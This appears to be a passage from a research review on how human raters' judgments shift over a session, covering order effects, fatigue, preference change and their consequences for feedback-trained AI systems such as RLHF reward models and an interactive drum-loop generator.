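A teacher may also judge a learner against its own past behavior. On average, the people who trained the virtual dog rewarded a passable step only if the dog had behaved badly before. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, with "policy" meaning the learner's current way of choosing actions.

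Earlier researchers noticed that trainers give less feedback as an agent learns. Fatigue could explain that decline equally well. The dog experiment rules out fatigue because all three groups rated the step at the same point in the session.

To describe such feedback mathematically, MacGlashan and colleagues use a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

advantage of an action = value of taking that action − average value of what the learner currently does

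Suppose a learner can choose between three routes worth 0, 5 and 10. While it nearly always takes the worst route, the middle one has an advantage of about +5 over the learner's usual result, so choosing it deserves praise. Once the learner has learned to take the best route, the middle one's advantage drops to about −5, and choosing it deserves criticism. As the learner settles on the best route, that route's advantage falls to zero and the trainer can stop commenting.

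The advantage, averaged over everything the learner currently does, is always exactly zero. If a trainer graded purely by advantage, a plot of their average ratings over time would therefore be flat whether the learner improved enormously or learned nothing.

Real trainers do not follow the formula closely. It predicts ratings of about zero from people whose dog had behaved passably all along, since nothing had changed, but their ratings were clearly negative. It also predicts that people who had seen a good dog would be harsher than this group, but they were not. So the experiment does not show that people compute anything like an advantage, and some participants may just have been punishing a lack of progress.

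The finding changed how a learner should use ratings. TAMER, an earlier method, treats feedback as a score for the action itself, regardless of how the learner was behaving at the time. MacGlashan and colleagues report that it can unlearn good behaviour as the trainer gives less praise. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats each rating as an estimate of the advantage. It makes an action more likely after a positive rating and less likely after a negative one, in proportion to the rating. They used it to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours.

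The reward models in RLHF and the critic in the drum-loop program both return to the older assumption that a judgment depends only on the output being rated. A "like" from the third trial therefore counts as much as one from the seventieth. If the early like meant only "better than the last two", the critic learns that a mediocre loop is good. Even a test that measured progress perfectly would then be measuring a model trained on distorted ratings.

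### Evaluations that rise with experience

The comparisons described so far tend to make a rater stricter as a model improves. Experience with the task itself seems to push the other way. O'Connor and Cheema (2018), in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, report that people give higher ratings the longer they have been evaluating. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* gives the details of their studies:

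- Three judges on the television show *Dancing With the Stars* gave 5,511 scores over 20 seasons, and their averages rose from season to season. Further analysis indicated that better dancing was not the reason.
- In 991 course sections at an American university, teachers gave higher grades the more often they had taught a course. The average went from a B+ to an A− over about 20 repetitions, and neither better students nor general grade inflation explained it.
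- In an experiment, 168 students read ten short stories in random order, one a day over two weeks. They tended to rate each story more highly than the one before.

The experiment is the most convincing of the three because the stories were in random order, so later ones were no better than earlier ones on average. With real dancers and students, some unmeasured improvement might remain.

O'Connor and Cheema suggest that ratings rise because rating gets easier with practice and people mistake this ease for a quality of the item. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, and they did not believe that their ratings had become more favourable. In a similar online study, people who found rating easier also gave higher ratings. But these self-reports show only that ease and ratings rose together. A stronger test would be to make rating easier for half the participants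 from the start and check whether they give higher ratings.

Ratings of the stories rose even though their order was random, so random order does not prevent the rise. It is less clear how much of the effect would appear in a ten-minute session of live ratings, since the students rated one story a day and the television judges judged over years.

### Order effects in labels for training data

People who label data for machine learning work through long lists of items, often in the same order as their colleagues. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) re-analysed several widely used sets of such labels to test whether a worker's previous label predicted the next one. The analysis controlled for the correct answer, which came from experts or, for translations, from the average of many workers' labels.

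Mathur and colleagues studied two tasks with yes-or-no answers, deciding whether one sentence follows from another and deciding which of two events happened first. In both, reasonably accurate workers who had just given an answer were less likely to give it again. The odds fell by about 16% in the sentence task and 43% in the event task. Mathur and colleagues suggest this is due to contrast or the gambler's fallacy, the feeling that after several "yes" answers a "no" is due. They had to exclude workers who pressed the same button throughout. With those workers included, the estimate for the event task reversed, making a repeated answer look more likely, so carelessness can look like assimilation.

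When workers scored translations on a 100-point slider, each score had a small positive influence on the next. A previous score one standard deviation higher raised the next by 0.03 standard deviations among good workers and by 0.19 among workers who had failed the quality checks. Among good workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they needed time to settle on a scale. This is one reason to expect ratings to be most distorted at the start of a live session, when the model has little else to learn from.

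Averaging ratings from many people does not necessarily remove small effects of this kind. For a single worker, translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging over 15 workers reduced the difference only to 0.12, because all 15 had seen the items in the same order. Mathur and colleagues recommend a separate random order for each worker, so that the errors differ and averaging removes them.

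Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, studied the effect of an item's position in the list rather than the effect of the previous item. Their 908 annotators labelled tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". Beck and colleagues think fatigue or boredom may be the cause. Annotators may instead have grown more lenient, as O'Connor and Cheema would predict, or got used to the language. The data cannot separate these explanations, because everyone who labelled a given batch saw it in the same order.

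The shared order also makes the decline less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The 44,550 labels came from only 60 batches. If the more offensive tweets happened to fall early in some batches, all 15 annotators of those batches would have recorded the same accidental decline. The paper's standard errors are about the size one gets by treating all the labels as independent.

The order of the questions matters too, according to *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023), the source of these tweet labels. Annotators who judged all their tweets for offensive language first labeled 59.0% of them offensive, compared with 54.4% for annotators who had already judged the same tweets for hate speech. The hate speech label was also less common in the second pass (31.8% against 33.5%). Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on each set of labels,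 and the models' predictions for new tweets differed somewhat, although any two training runs would produce some disagreement.

More recent evidence is thin. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had annotators score texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). One annotator said afterwards that, after several subjective texts in a row, they may have started looking for signs of objectivity and so scored the next text as more objective. This is a first-hand account of a contrast effect, but the researchers did not measure the effect.

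### Why the direction differs between tasks

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in analysis. Huang and colleagues found a pull of 0.21 from the previous rating because they held the value of the previous face constant. Without that step, their averages imply a plain correlation of about 0.16 between neighbouring ratings. That is very close to the 0.17 for White faces and 0.15 for Chinese faces in *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (Kramer, Jones and Sharma, 2013), which had no independent values for the faces. The translation scores are a real exception, since their 0.03 is far below all of these figures.

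Similarity between neighbouring items also seems to matter. The 34 White students in Kramer and colleagues' first experiment showed a correlation of 0.22 when the previous face was of the same sex and 0.11 when it was not. This difference appeared for White faces but not for Chinese ones, perhaps because the students took less notice of sex in faces of another race. Kramer and colleagues also cite a gymnastics experiment in which judges' scores showed assimilation if they believed two gymnasts came from the same country, and contrast if they believed the countries differed. If this applies to generated music, the effect could shift from contrast to assimilation during a session, because early loops differ widely from each other while later ones may share a style that the critic has come to favour.

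Similarity does not explain every result. Kramer notes that gymnastics judges at the 2004 Olympics showed assimilation, whereas a study of the 2009 gymnastics world championships found no effect of the previous gymnast.

The yes-or-no format alone doesn't explain contrast either. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment by Taubert and others (2016) in which people marked faces as attractive or unattractive, and an attractive face made them more likely to call the next one attractive. Of these tasks, this is the closest to pressing "like" or "dislike" for a drum loop, because in both people make a quick judgment of taste with two buttons. But the faces were on screen for only about 0.3 seconds, while a drum loop plays for eight seconds, and Kramer points out that such brief displays tend to produce assimilation and longer ones contrast.

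## What do practice and fatigue do over a session?

Ratings change as a person judges more items, whatever those items are. This is separate from order effects, which depend on the items just judged. Practice makes answers more consistent because people get to know the task. Fatigue and boredom make answers noisier, so someone who hears the same loop twice is more likely to rate it differently. People may also take shortcuts, such as pressing "like" before a loop has finished.

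Survey researchers call such shortcuts satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with less effort instead of looking for the best one. *Surely Shorter is Better?* (Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues, 2025) summarizes Krosnick's 1991 explanation that people satisfice when a task is difficult, when they lack the ability to do it well, or when they lack motivation. Rating a drum loop is hardly more difficult on the eightieth trial than on the first, so a long session probably encourages satisficing mainly by reducing motivation.

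### How noise and shortcuts change the like rate

The model in the first section assumed that raters are equally consistent throughout the session and that they consider every item. Two lines relax these assumptions:

log-odds of a like on a considered trial = s × (q + d)

chance of a like = (1 − g) × chance on a considered trial + g × r

As before, q is the quality of the model and d is a shift in how strict the rater is. The rater's consistency, s, starts the session at 1. Practice raises it and fatigue lowers it. The rater takes a shortcut on a share g of trials, and r is the chance that the shortcut ends in a like. This chance is 1 if the shortcut is always to press "like" and 0.5 if it is to press a button at random.

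Suppose a listener would initially like 70% of one model's loops and 30% of another's.

| What changes | Better model | Worse model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Practice doubles s | 84% | 16% | about 69 points |
| Fatigue halves s | 60% | 40% | about 21 points |
| "Always like" on one trial in five | 76% | 44% | 32 points |
| "Always dislike" on one trial in five | 56% | 24% | 32 points |

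Noise in the ratings pulls both models' like rates towards 50%, so the better model gets fewer likes and the worse one gets more. If raters take a shortcut such as always choosing "like", both rates rise.

Noisier ratings can therefore look like learning. If listeners like 20% of a system's loops at the start and then tire enough to halve s, they will like 33% at the end, even if the system has learned nothing and the listeners are just as strict. The share of likes rises because random errors flip more dislikes than likes, as there are more dislikes to begin with. This effect would account for nearly all of the rise from 20% to 35% that Alain and colleagues warned about.

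In an evaluation phase with shuffled items, noise and shortcuts affect both models equally, so they shrink the gap between the models' ratings without reversing it. If the drum-loop listeners had been tired enough to halve s, true like rates of 37% and 54% would have appeared as 43% and 52%. The experimenters would then have needed about four times as many ratings to detect the difference.

Pairwise comparisons do not solve this problem. The shift d cancels out, but s still multiplies the difference between the two items. If the program chooses the sides at random, a rater who always picks the item on the left pulls every result towards 50%.

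### Survey experiments on length

Surveys provide better evidence than live sessions of how time affects judgments, because the experimenter can ask some people a question early and others the same question late. This is impossible in a learning phase, since late items come from a later version of the model.

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, randomized the order of blocks of related questions in an online questionnaire. People answered later questions faster and gave shorter answers to open-ended ones. In grids, where respondents rate a list of statements on the same scale, later answers were more uniform. Revilla and Hoehne (2020) add that people skipped more questions near the end. Sandelin (2022), in *Effects of questionnaire length*, cites three other studies, published between 1981 and 2007, that found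 larger measurement errors in late questions.

Faster answers alone could be a sign of practice, because people who know the format need less time to read each question. The shorter and more uniform answers are harder to explain by practice and suggest less effort. In a learning phase, uniform answers would be ambiguous, because a long run of likes could come from a bored listener or from a model that has become good.

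Hanson and colleagues found no such decline when they varied the length of a whole questionnaire. In 2021 they invited 4,000 Austrian households to take part in the European Social Survey, online or on paper. Half received a version estimated to take 50 minutes, and half received a 35-minute version that left out two modules. Both versions took about ten minutes longer than estimated. Of the 121 questions that were identical in both versions, people skipped an average of 3.4 in the long version and 3.2 in the short one, a difference well within what chance could produce.

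The researchers also measured how much each person's answers varied across 21 questions about personal values in the last section of both versions, dividing the standard deviation by the mean. This ratio averaged 0.42 in one group and 0.43 in the other. With roughly 700 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.02, so a large loss of effort in the longer version is unlikely.

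These results are compatible with those of Galesic and Bosnjak, who compared early questions with late ones, while Hanson and colleagues compared people who had all been answering for at least half an hour. If effort declines in the first 20 minutes and then levels off, both studies would have found what they did. The format may also matter. The Austrian questionnaire presented the values questions one at a time, while Galesic and Bosnjak measured how uniform the answers were in grids, where it is easy to tick the same column for every question.

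The people who tire most easily may also have declined the longer questionnaire. In Austria, 38% responded to the shorter questionnaire and 34% to the longer one. In Galesic and Bosnjak's survey, 75% of people started when told it would take 10 minutes, and 62% started when told 30 minutes. A study of long rating sessions that recruits volunteers may underestimate fatigue for the same reason.

Practice can also teach people shortcuts. Hanson and colleagues mention survey respondents who deliberately give answers that let them skip follow-up questions. In the air-taxi study described earlier, a session ended as soon as a participant gave a display the best possible ratings, so a tired participant who noticed this could have finished early by giving top marks.

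### Do repeated choices become noisier?

Economists have studied fatigue in choice experiments, which resemble the pairwise comparisons used to train models. Respondents repeatedly choose between a few options, such as a slow free road and a faster toll road. Researchers then estimate how much each attribute affects the choices. They can also estimate s separately for each choice in the sequence, usually setting it to 1 for the first. A fall in s suggests fatigue, and a rise suggests practice.

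For years, researchers who wanted to keep these surveys short cited a 1994 study by Bradley and Daly, in which people's choices became noisier over a series of up to 16. Daly later re-examined the question with Hess and Hensher in *Not bored yet* (2012), using five transport surveys. Each respondent saw the choices in random order, so difficult ones were no more likely to come late than early. The table gives the paper's estimates of s at the last choice for the groups in four of the surveys.

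| Respondents | Number of choices | s at the last choice (first = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, first sample | 8 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, second sample | 8 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll road, third sample | 8 | 1.23 |
| Rail time, cost and safety | 15 | 1.42–1.64 over the last three |
| Danish commuters | 8 | 1.21 |
| Danish non-commuters | 8 | 0.61 |
| Sydney commuters | 16 | 1.34 |
| Sydney non-commuters | 16 | 1.09 |

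Chance alone would be unlikely to produce rises as large as those in the second and third Atlanta samples, but they are still modest. An s of 1.23 turns a 70% preference into a 74% one. In the remaining survey, from another Australian city, Hess and colleagues also found no sign of fatigue and perhaps some learning.

The Danish non-commuters look like an exception only because so many of them picked the option on the left in the first choice that travel time had no detectable effect on their answers. This made their choices easy to predict, and the statistical model treats predictable choices as consistent ones. At the second choice s dropped to 0.35, then rose unevenly to 0.61. An analyst who looked only at s would have wrongly concluded that these people began well and then tired. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may simplify an unfamiliar first task by taking the first option.

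Other studies do find fatigue. Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, asked people to choose between high-speed internet services. Answer quality stayed steady among people who replied by mail but declined among those who replied online. Three studies that Hess and colleagues review found that learning dominated over the first six, nine or ten choices and fatigue came later. In a fourth, with 96 choices, consistency also rose and then fell. Bech and others (2010) gave different people 5, 9, 13 or 17 choices. Those with nine answered more consistently than those with five, while those with 17 answered slightly less consistently.

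Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement:

- Bradley and Daly built each person's choices from the same nine options, so people may have become bored with seeing them again. Hess and colleagues consider this a possible reason for the unusual result. A live session could cause similar boredom if the model settles on one style.
- Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies randomized the order of the choices. Without this, a run of difficult choices near the end looks like fatigue.
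- People who answer online may pay less attention. This fits Savage and Waldman's result but cannot be the whole explanation, because the rail survey also ran online and showed no decline over 15 choices.
- Familiar decisions may be less tiring. The two Atlanta samples that became more consistent included more people who travelled for work.

An average can also hide opposite changes in different people. Campbell, Boeri and colleagues (2015), in *Learning, fatigue and preference formation in discrete choice experiments*, asked people about protecting rare fish in an Irish lake. Their statistical model let each respondent follow a different pattern across the early, middle and late choices. About two-thirds kept the same preferences and chose with the same consistency throughout. The rest changed in one respect or the other, most commonly learning early on and showing fatigue towards the end.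 The researchers inferred these groups from the choices and did not measure tiredness directly, so someone who changed their mind about the fish late in the survey could also count as fatigued.

The evidence doesn't support a general rule that people become noisier within 16 choices, and it doesn't show what happens over a session of 140 ratings like the one in the drum-loop test. The experiment with 96 choices is the closest in length, and it found an eventual decline. But choosing between routes with several times and prices takes more thought than deciding whether one likes a drum loop, so the same number of ratings may not be as tiring.

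Hess and colleagues estimated almost the same trade-offs for a whole survey whether or not their model allowed for changes in s. In the third Atlanta sample, the estimated value of an hour of travel was $8.12 when the model ignored these changes and $8.09 when it allowed for them. But when the researchers analysed each choice in the sequence separately, the relative weight of time, cost and other attributes varied in every group except the first Atlanta sample, by more than changes in s could explain. Most of this variation looked random, but there was a trend in some groups, which might mean that people were still working out what they wanted.

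*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes an active-learning program that uses people's past accuracy, mood and tiredness to decide who should label each item. The program reduced labelling errors, but the annotators were simulated, and Mortágua assumed that fatigue worsened their performance by 2% or 4%. The result shows that the program can reduce errors if fatigue has an effect of this size, but it is not evidence that fatigue affects human annotators this much.

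### Session limits and warm-up trials

Recommendation BT.500 of the International Telecommunication Union, a standard for tests in which viewers rate television pictures, limits a session to about half an hour. The first session starts with about five presentations whose scores the experimenters discard, so that viewers can settle into the task. Each later session starts with about three such presentations.

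The drum-loop study's 140 ratings took roughly 20 minutes, within the ITU's half-hour limit. But the ITU standard is for picture-quality tests, where the rater's answers do not change what comes next. For drum loops or chatbot answers, half an hour is a reasonable starting point, not a measured threshold. It is also close to what people say they will accept. Hanson and colleagues cite a survey in which German online panellists put the ideal questionnaire length at 10 to 15 minutes and the maximum at 20 to 28.

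A warm-up of five eight-second loops takes less than a minute, and the Danish choices suggest that the first answer can be much less informative than the second. In a live session, the program should leave the warm-up ratings out of both training and analysis, since a few careless early answers can change which loops it plays next. The warm-up is also a convenient time to play the very bad and very good examples that reduce range effects.

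The evaluation phase needs similar protection because it comes last, when raters are most tired. A short break before it, followed by a few more discarded trials, might restore some of their attention. A break of several days is riskier because some people do not return. Hanson and colleagues describe an experiment by Peytchev and others (2020) in which a 30-minute questionnaire had a higher response rate than the same questionnaire split into two separate 15-minute parts. Shorter sessions also produce fewer ratings per person, so the experimenter must recruit more people to collect the same number.

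### Could stress push raters in the same direction?

Fatigue noise weakens the preferences in a dataset but does not favour any kind of answer. A change that makes many raters prefer the same kind of answer would do more harm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that stress might cause such a change in RLHF data. They suggest that raters under sustained strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation over answers that move on to practical advice.

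Suppose raters under strain make 20% of the judgments, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. If raters would otherwise split evenly, 53% of all judgments would favour that answer. A reward model that fits these judgments exactly would give the comforting answer an advantage of 0.12 in log-odds.

Training can then enlarge this advantage. RLHF includes a penalty that keeps the main model close to its starting point. In the ideal case, an extra reward of Δr multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1, for example, an advantage of 0.12 makes those odds about 3.3 times what they would be without the shift.

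Shared working conditions would also make the estimate of the shift much less certain, although the average shift would still be three points. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments give only as much information as those of about 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that they have no direct evidence of such a change in RLHF raters, and all the paper's figures for raters are illustrations. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material. It shows that some of this work is distressing, but not that distress changes which chatbot answer people choose.

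The paper proposes an audit that would give models 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measure how soon and how strongly the answers offer validation. The proposed pilot would apply these measures to three versions of one openly available model, taken from successive stages of its training. Even a clear difference between the versions would not be evidence that raters were stressed, because a company may deliberately train a model to be warm, and because another language model, GPT-4o, supplied preference ratings for this model's training. The pilot can therefore test only whether the measures work.

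The hypothesis also predicts that raters will prefer validating answers more strongly the longer they have worked with distressing material. Checking this requires companies' records of who rated what and when, and even then a change in the mix of prompts could produce the same trend. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies that compare ratings under neutral and stressful conditions. These would test the cause directly, but they would need ethical review because they could distress the participants.

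## Does rating change what a person likes?

Tired raters report their preferences less accurately. Rating may also change the preferences themselves, so a listener likes different music at the end of a session than at the start. As in the drum-loop test, shuffling the items in the evaluation phase does not remove this problem.

### A stricter rater or a different taste

An experimenter can tell a criterion shift from a taste change by having a person rate the same items twice and checking whether the ranking of the items has changed. The table shows invented rates at which a rater likes four drum loops. The criterion shift adds 0.8 to every loop's log-odds of being liked, and the last column shows the rates when the rater's consistency, s, is halved.

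| Loop | At the start | After a criterion shift | After a taste change | With noisier ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy loop A | 80% | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| Busy loop B | 60% | 77% | 20% | 55% |
| Sparse loop C | 40% | 60% | 80% | 45% |
| Sparse loop D | 20% | 36% | 60% | 33% |
| Average | 50% | 66% | 50% | 50% |

After the taste change, this listener prefers sparse loops to busy ones but still likes half of what they hear, so a plot of the average rating would show no change.

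An experimenter sees single button presses, not how often a person likes a loop. Someone who likes a loop on 80% of hearings will give different answers on two hearings 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if their taste is perfectly stable, so some reordering is normal. The time between the two ratings helps to tell this noise from a change in taste. Agreement should fall as the gap grows if taste is changing, but with noise alone, ratings made five days apart should agree as often as ratings made five minutes apart.

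Memory could spoil this test, because people who remember their first answer may repeat it. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* (Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli, 2023) measured the effect of memory. Fifty people rated the beauty of 75 photographs, each shown with a name such as "Brooke" or "Fred". They later rated the photographs twice more, once while looking at them and once from memory with only the name as a cue. The ratings from memory were much further from the originals than the ratings made while looking, with nearly seven times the variance. Over several experiments, memory changed the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10% if the set contained at least nine images. The effect was far larger when people rated a single image repeatedly.

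The variance also grew in proportion to the number of images in the set raised to the power 0.15, so ten times as many images would give about 40% more variance. Ratings might therefore become less repeatable as listeners hear more loops during a session, even if their taste stays the same.

### Liking what one has met before

People often come to like something more just because they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. One explanation is that familiar things are easier to take in, and people mistake this ease for liking. O'Connor and Cheema gave a similar reason for the rise in ratings with practice. Another explanation for the effect is that people are wary of new things and relax once they find them harmless.

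A meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that liking typically follows an inverted U. It rises with the first exposures, then levels off and eventually falls. The simplest equation for such a curve is

liking after n exposures = a + b × n − c × n²

where b and c are positive. More repetition stops helping at n = b/(2c). If b were 0.1 points and c were 0.0025, for example, liking would peak after 20 exposures and return to its original level after 40.

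The shape of the curve depended on the conditions, so there is no universal turning point. The inverted U appeared for visual items but not for sounds. It also appeared when each exposure lasted less than 10 seconds or more than a minute, and when people rated the items after all the exposures were over. An eight-second drum loop meets only the length condition, since it is a sound and the listener rates it immediately. We therefore can't assume that boredom will cancel out any growth in liking during a drum session.

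The drum program also never deliberately repeats a loop, so mere exposure would have to act on the sounds or the style. Eighty loops with four sounds each make 320 uses of a library of 340 sounds, or about one use per sound if the program picks them evenly. If the critic comes to favour 40 sounds and the last 40 loops use only those, the listener hears each of them about four more times. The listener has then heard the sounds that the final critic favours most often, so any mere exposure effect would raise the ratings of that critic's loops in the evaluation phase.

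The mere exposure effect does not appear in every experiment. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports a study that found no such effect for faces. The researchers suggest that participants may be reluctant to say they like or dislike a person based on the face alone, and would probably be less reluctant to judge a song or an image.

### Liking what one has chosen

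Choosing an item may also make a person like it more. Psychologists have studied this since 1956 with an experiment called the free-choice paradigm. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. On average, the chosen item's rating rises and the rejected item's rating falls, and the sum of these two changes is called the spread. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable about having rejected something attractive, so they come to think less of it.

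In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen raised the serious objection that, if ratings are noisy, the ratings of the chosen and rejected items will spread apart even when choosing doesn't change what the person likes, because the choice reveals which item the person already preferred.

Suppose a listener rates two loops 6 out of 10 each, but her true liking is 7 for one and 5 for the other. If she chooses the loop she prefers, her next ratings will average 7 for the chosen loop and 5 for the rejected one. The chosen loop has gained a point and the rejected loop has lost one, so the spread is 2, although her taste has not changed. If she chooses the loop she prefers only 80% of the time, the average spread is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The average spread is zero only if her choices are unrelated to her liking.

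Chen and Risen apply the same reasoning to an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007). Four-year-olds chose between two items they had rated equally, A and B, and then between the rejected item, B, and a third equally rated item, C. They chose B only 37% of the time, which seemed to show that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But three orders of preference are consistent with choosing A over B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only the first places B above C. Children with fixed preferences would therefore choose B about a third of the time.

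Chen and Risen measured the spurious part of the spread by adding a control group that ranked the items twice before choosing. Any spread between its two rankings cannot result from the choice, because the choice came later. Students ranked 15 art prints, and each at some point chose between the two they had originally ranked seventh and ninth. In the first experiment, this was one of 12 choices, only one of which would determine the print they received. In the second, participants knew they would get the print they chose.

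| Experiment | Spread if the choice came between the rankings | Spread if the choice came after both rankings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 |
| Second (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

About 80% of the spread in the first experiment, and nearly half in the second, would have appeared without the choice. Neither experiment showed conclusively that choosing added to the spread (p = 0.06 in the second), but the first was too small to rule out an effect as large as the second one's. Pooling the two gives an added spread of about 0.8 ranks (standard error 0.4), which suggests that choosing has some effect.

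Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem in Chen and Risen's paper is wrong as stated, though it holds in a particular case. The control group's results are measurements that don't depend on the theorem, so the error does not undermine them.

Later reviews support a small effect of choice on preference. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) combined four studies with suitable controls and found an effect of 0.26 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis had estimated it at 0.61. In one of the four studies, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations, but the screen had shown only meaningless letters for two milliseconds. Their choices could not reveal any existing preference, yet they later gave higher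 ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen. When a computer made the choice, the ratings did not change.

In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman also reviewed experiments designed to avoid the artefact and concluded that the effect is real. But it may not extend to every kind of decision. *Does Choice Change Preferences?* (2021) reports that a large, preregistered online experiment on decisions under risk found no such effect.

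In a live session, the effect of choosing would probably apply mainly to items the person has already chosen, so testing with new items should limit it. Even if choosing has no effect, the statistical artefact can mislead an experimenter. Scores collected before and after a series of pairwise choices will rise for the chosen items and fall for the rejected ones, which could look as if the training had shaped the person's taste.

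### Refining what counts

Kulesza and colleagues call it concept evolution when a person's idea of a category changes during labelling. For instance, someone looking for web pages about cats may not consider whether a page selling cat posters counts until they see one.

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016), a talk by one of the paper's authors, reports that nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages in two sessions four weeks apart. On average, an expert gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times and changed the label on about 37 pages.

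Carelessness could explain some of these changes, but six of the nine experts also showed a significant imbalance on a test of symmetry, which compares how many pages moved into a category with how many moved out. Random mistakes should produce about the same number in each direction. With two labels and 37 changed pages, for example, a split of 25 to 12 would be significant.

The test detects whether a category has grown or shrunk, a change that resembles a criterion shift. It would miss an expert who dropped ten cat posters from the category and added ten lions. It also can't show whether the experts changed their minds while they were labelling or during the four weeks in between.

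Kulesza and colleagues' remedy is structured labelling, which lets people sort items into named groups within each category. Someone who groups the cat posters, for example, can later move them all from "cat" to "not cat". Amershi reports that people revised more labels with this tool and labelled more consistently. A music program could also let listeners revise their early ratings, but they would have to replay the loops, whereas a labeller can glance at a page.

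### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied whether people's moral choices stay the same over several days. In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two hypothetical patients who needed the same kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and the time already spent waiting.

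Six of the scenarios appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the patients' positions shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

Participants departed from their own most common answer an average of 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were evenly split. Someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their most common answer about 34% of the time over three sessions and 38% over five. In the hardest scenarios, participants did so more than half as often as someone tossing a coin would.

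Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes are more than random noise, because people wavered more in scenarios they found difficult and when they weighed more features. But a person with fixed preferences and noisy answers would also waver most when two patients seem almost equally deserving.

The researchers' comparison of whole sessions is better evidence of real change. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between the sessions increased (a rank correlation of −0.12). With only 60 answers per session, the models would disagree somewhat even if nothing had changed, but this alone would not make the disagreement grow with time. The trend is weak, accounting for only about 1.4% of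 the variation in the ranks. People becoming more careless over the sessions could also contribute to it.

The average hides large differences between people. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated scenarios, and how similar their models were from session to session. The four groups behaved differently:

- The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on fewer features as the study went on.
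- Another 49 gave consistent answers but had less stable models. They also came to use fewer features, though they had started with more.
- In a group of 55, the answers varied but the models were fairly stable. These people kept using many features throughout.
- The remaining 153 were unstable on both measures, and the weights they gave to different features changed a great deal.

Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained small neural networks on each person's own choices and tested them on that person's other choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Noisy answers alone could cause this difference. But when the researchers trained a network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors for the unstable group increased over time in three of four tests.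 Noise would explain that increase only if these people's answers had become steadily noisier.

### Do annotators have preferences to report?

The kidney study assumes that people have moral preferences, even if these change. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question this assumption for RLHF labels. They argue that many labels do not record stable preferences at all, and that researchers should check this before deciding how to combine them. They divide labels into four kinds:

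- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but has to press something.
- People build a constructed preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so it may be different next time.
- A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from misreading it.
- A genuine preference reflects the person's own values or tastes, although it may not be fully settled.

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Later studies found that offering "don't know" as an answer can change a survey's results considerably.

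Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets that use a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rate chatbot answers. When the same person rated two nearly identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 pairs. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. Across only three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17% by more than 30.

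The researchers also classified 44 PRISM cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to the same exchange. They judged 57% to be non-attitudes and 32% to be constructed preferences. These percentages can't be applied to RLHF labels in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They also report that every inconsistent rating of generic content, such as a greeting, was a non-attitude. This follows largely from their definition of a non-attitude, which depends partly on whether the content gives any basis for a preference.

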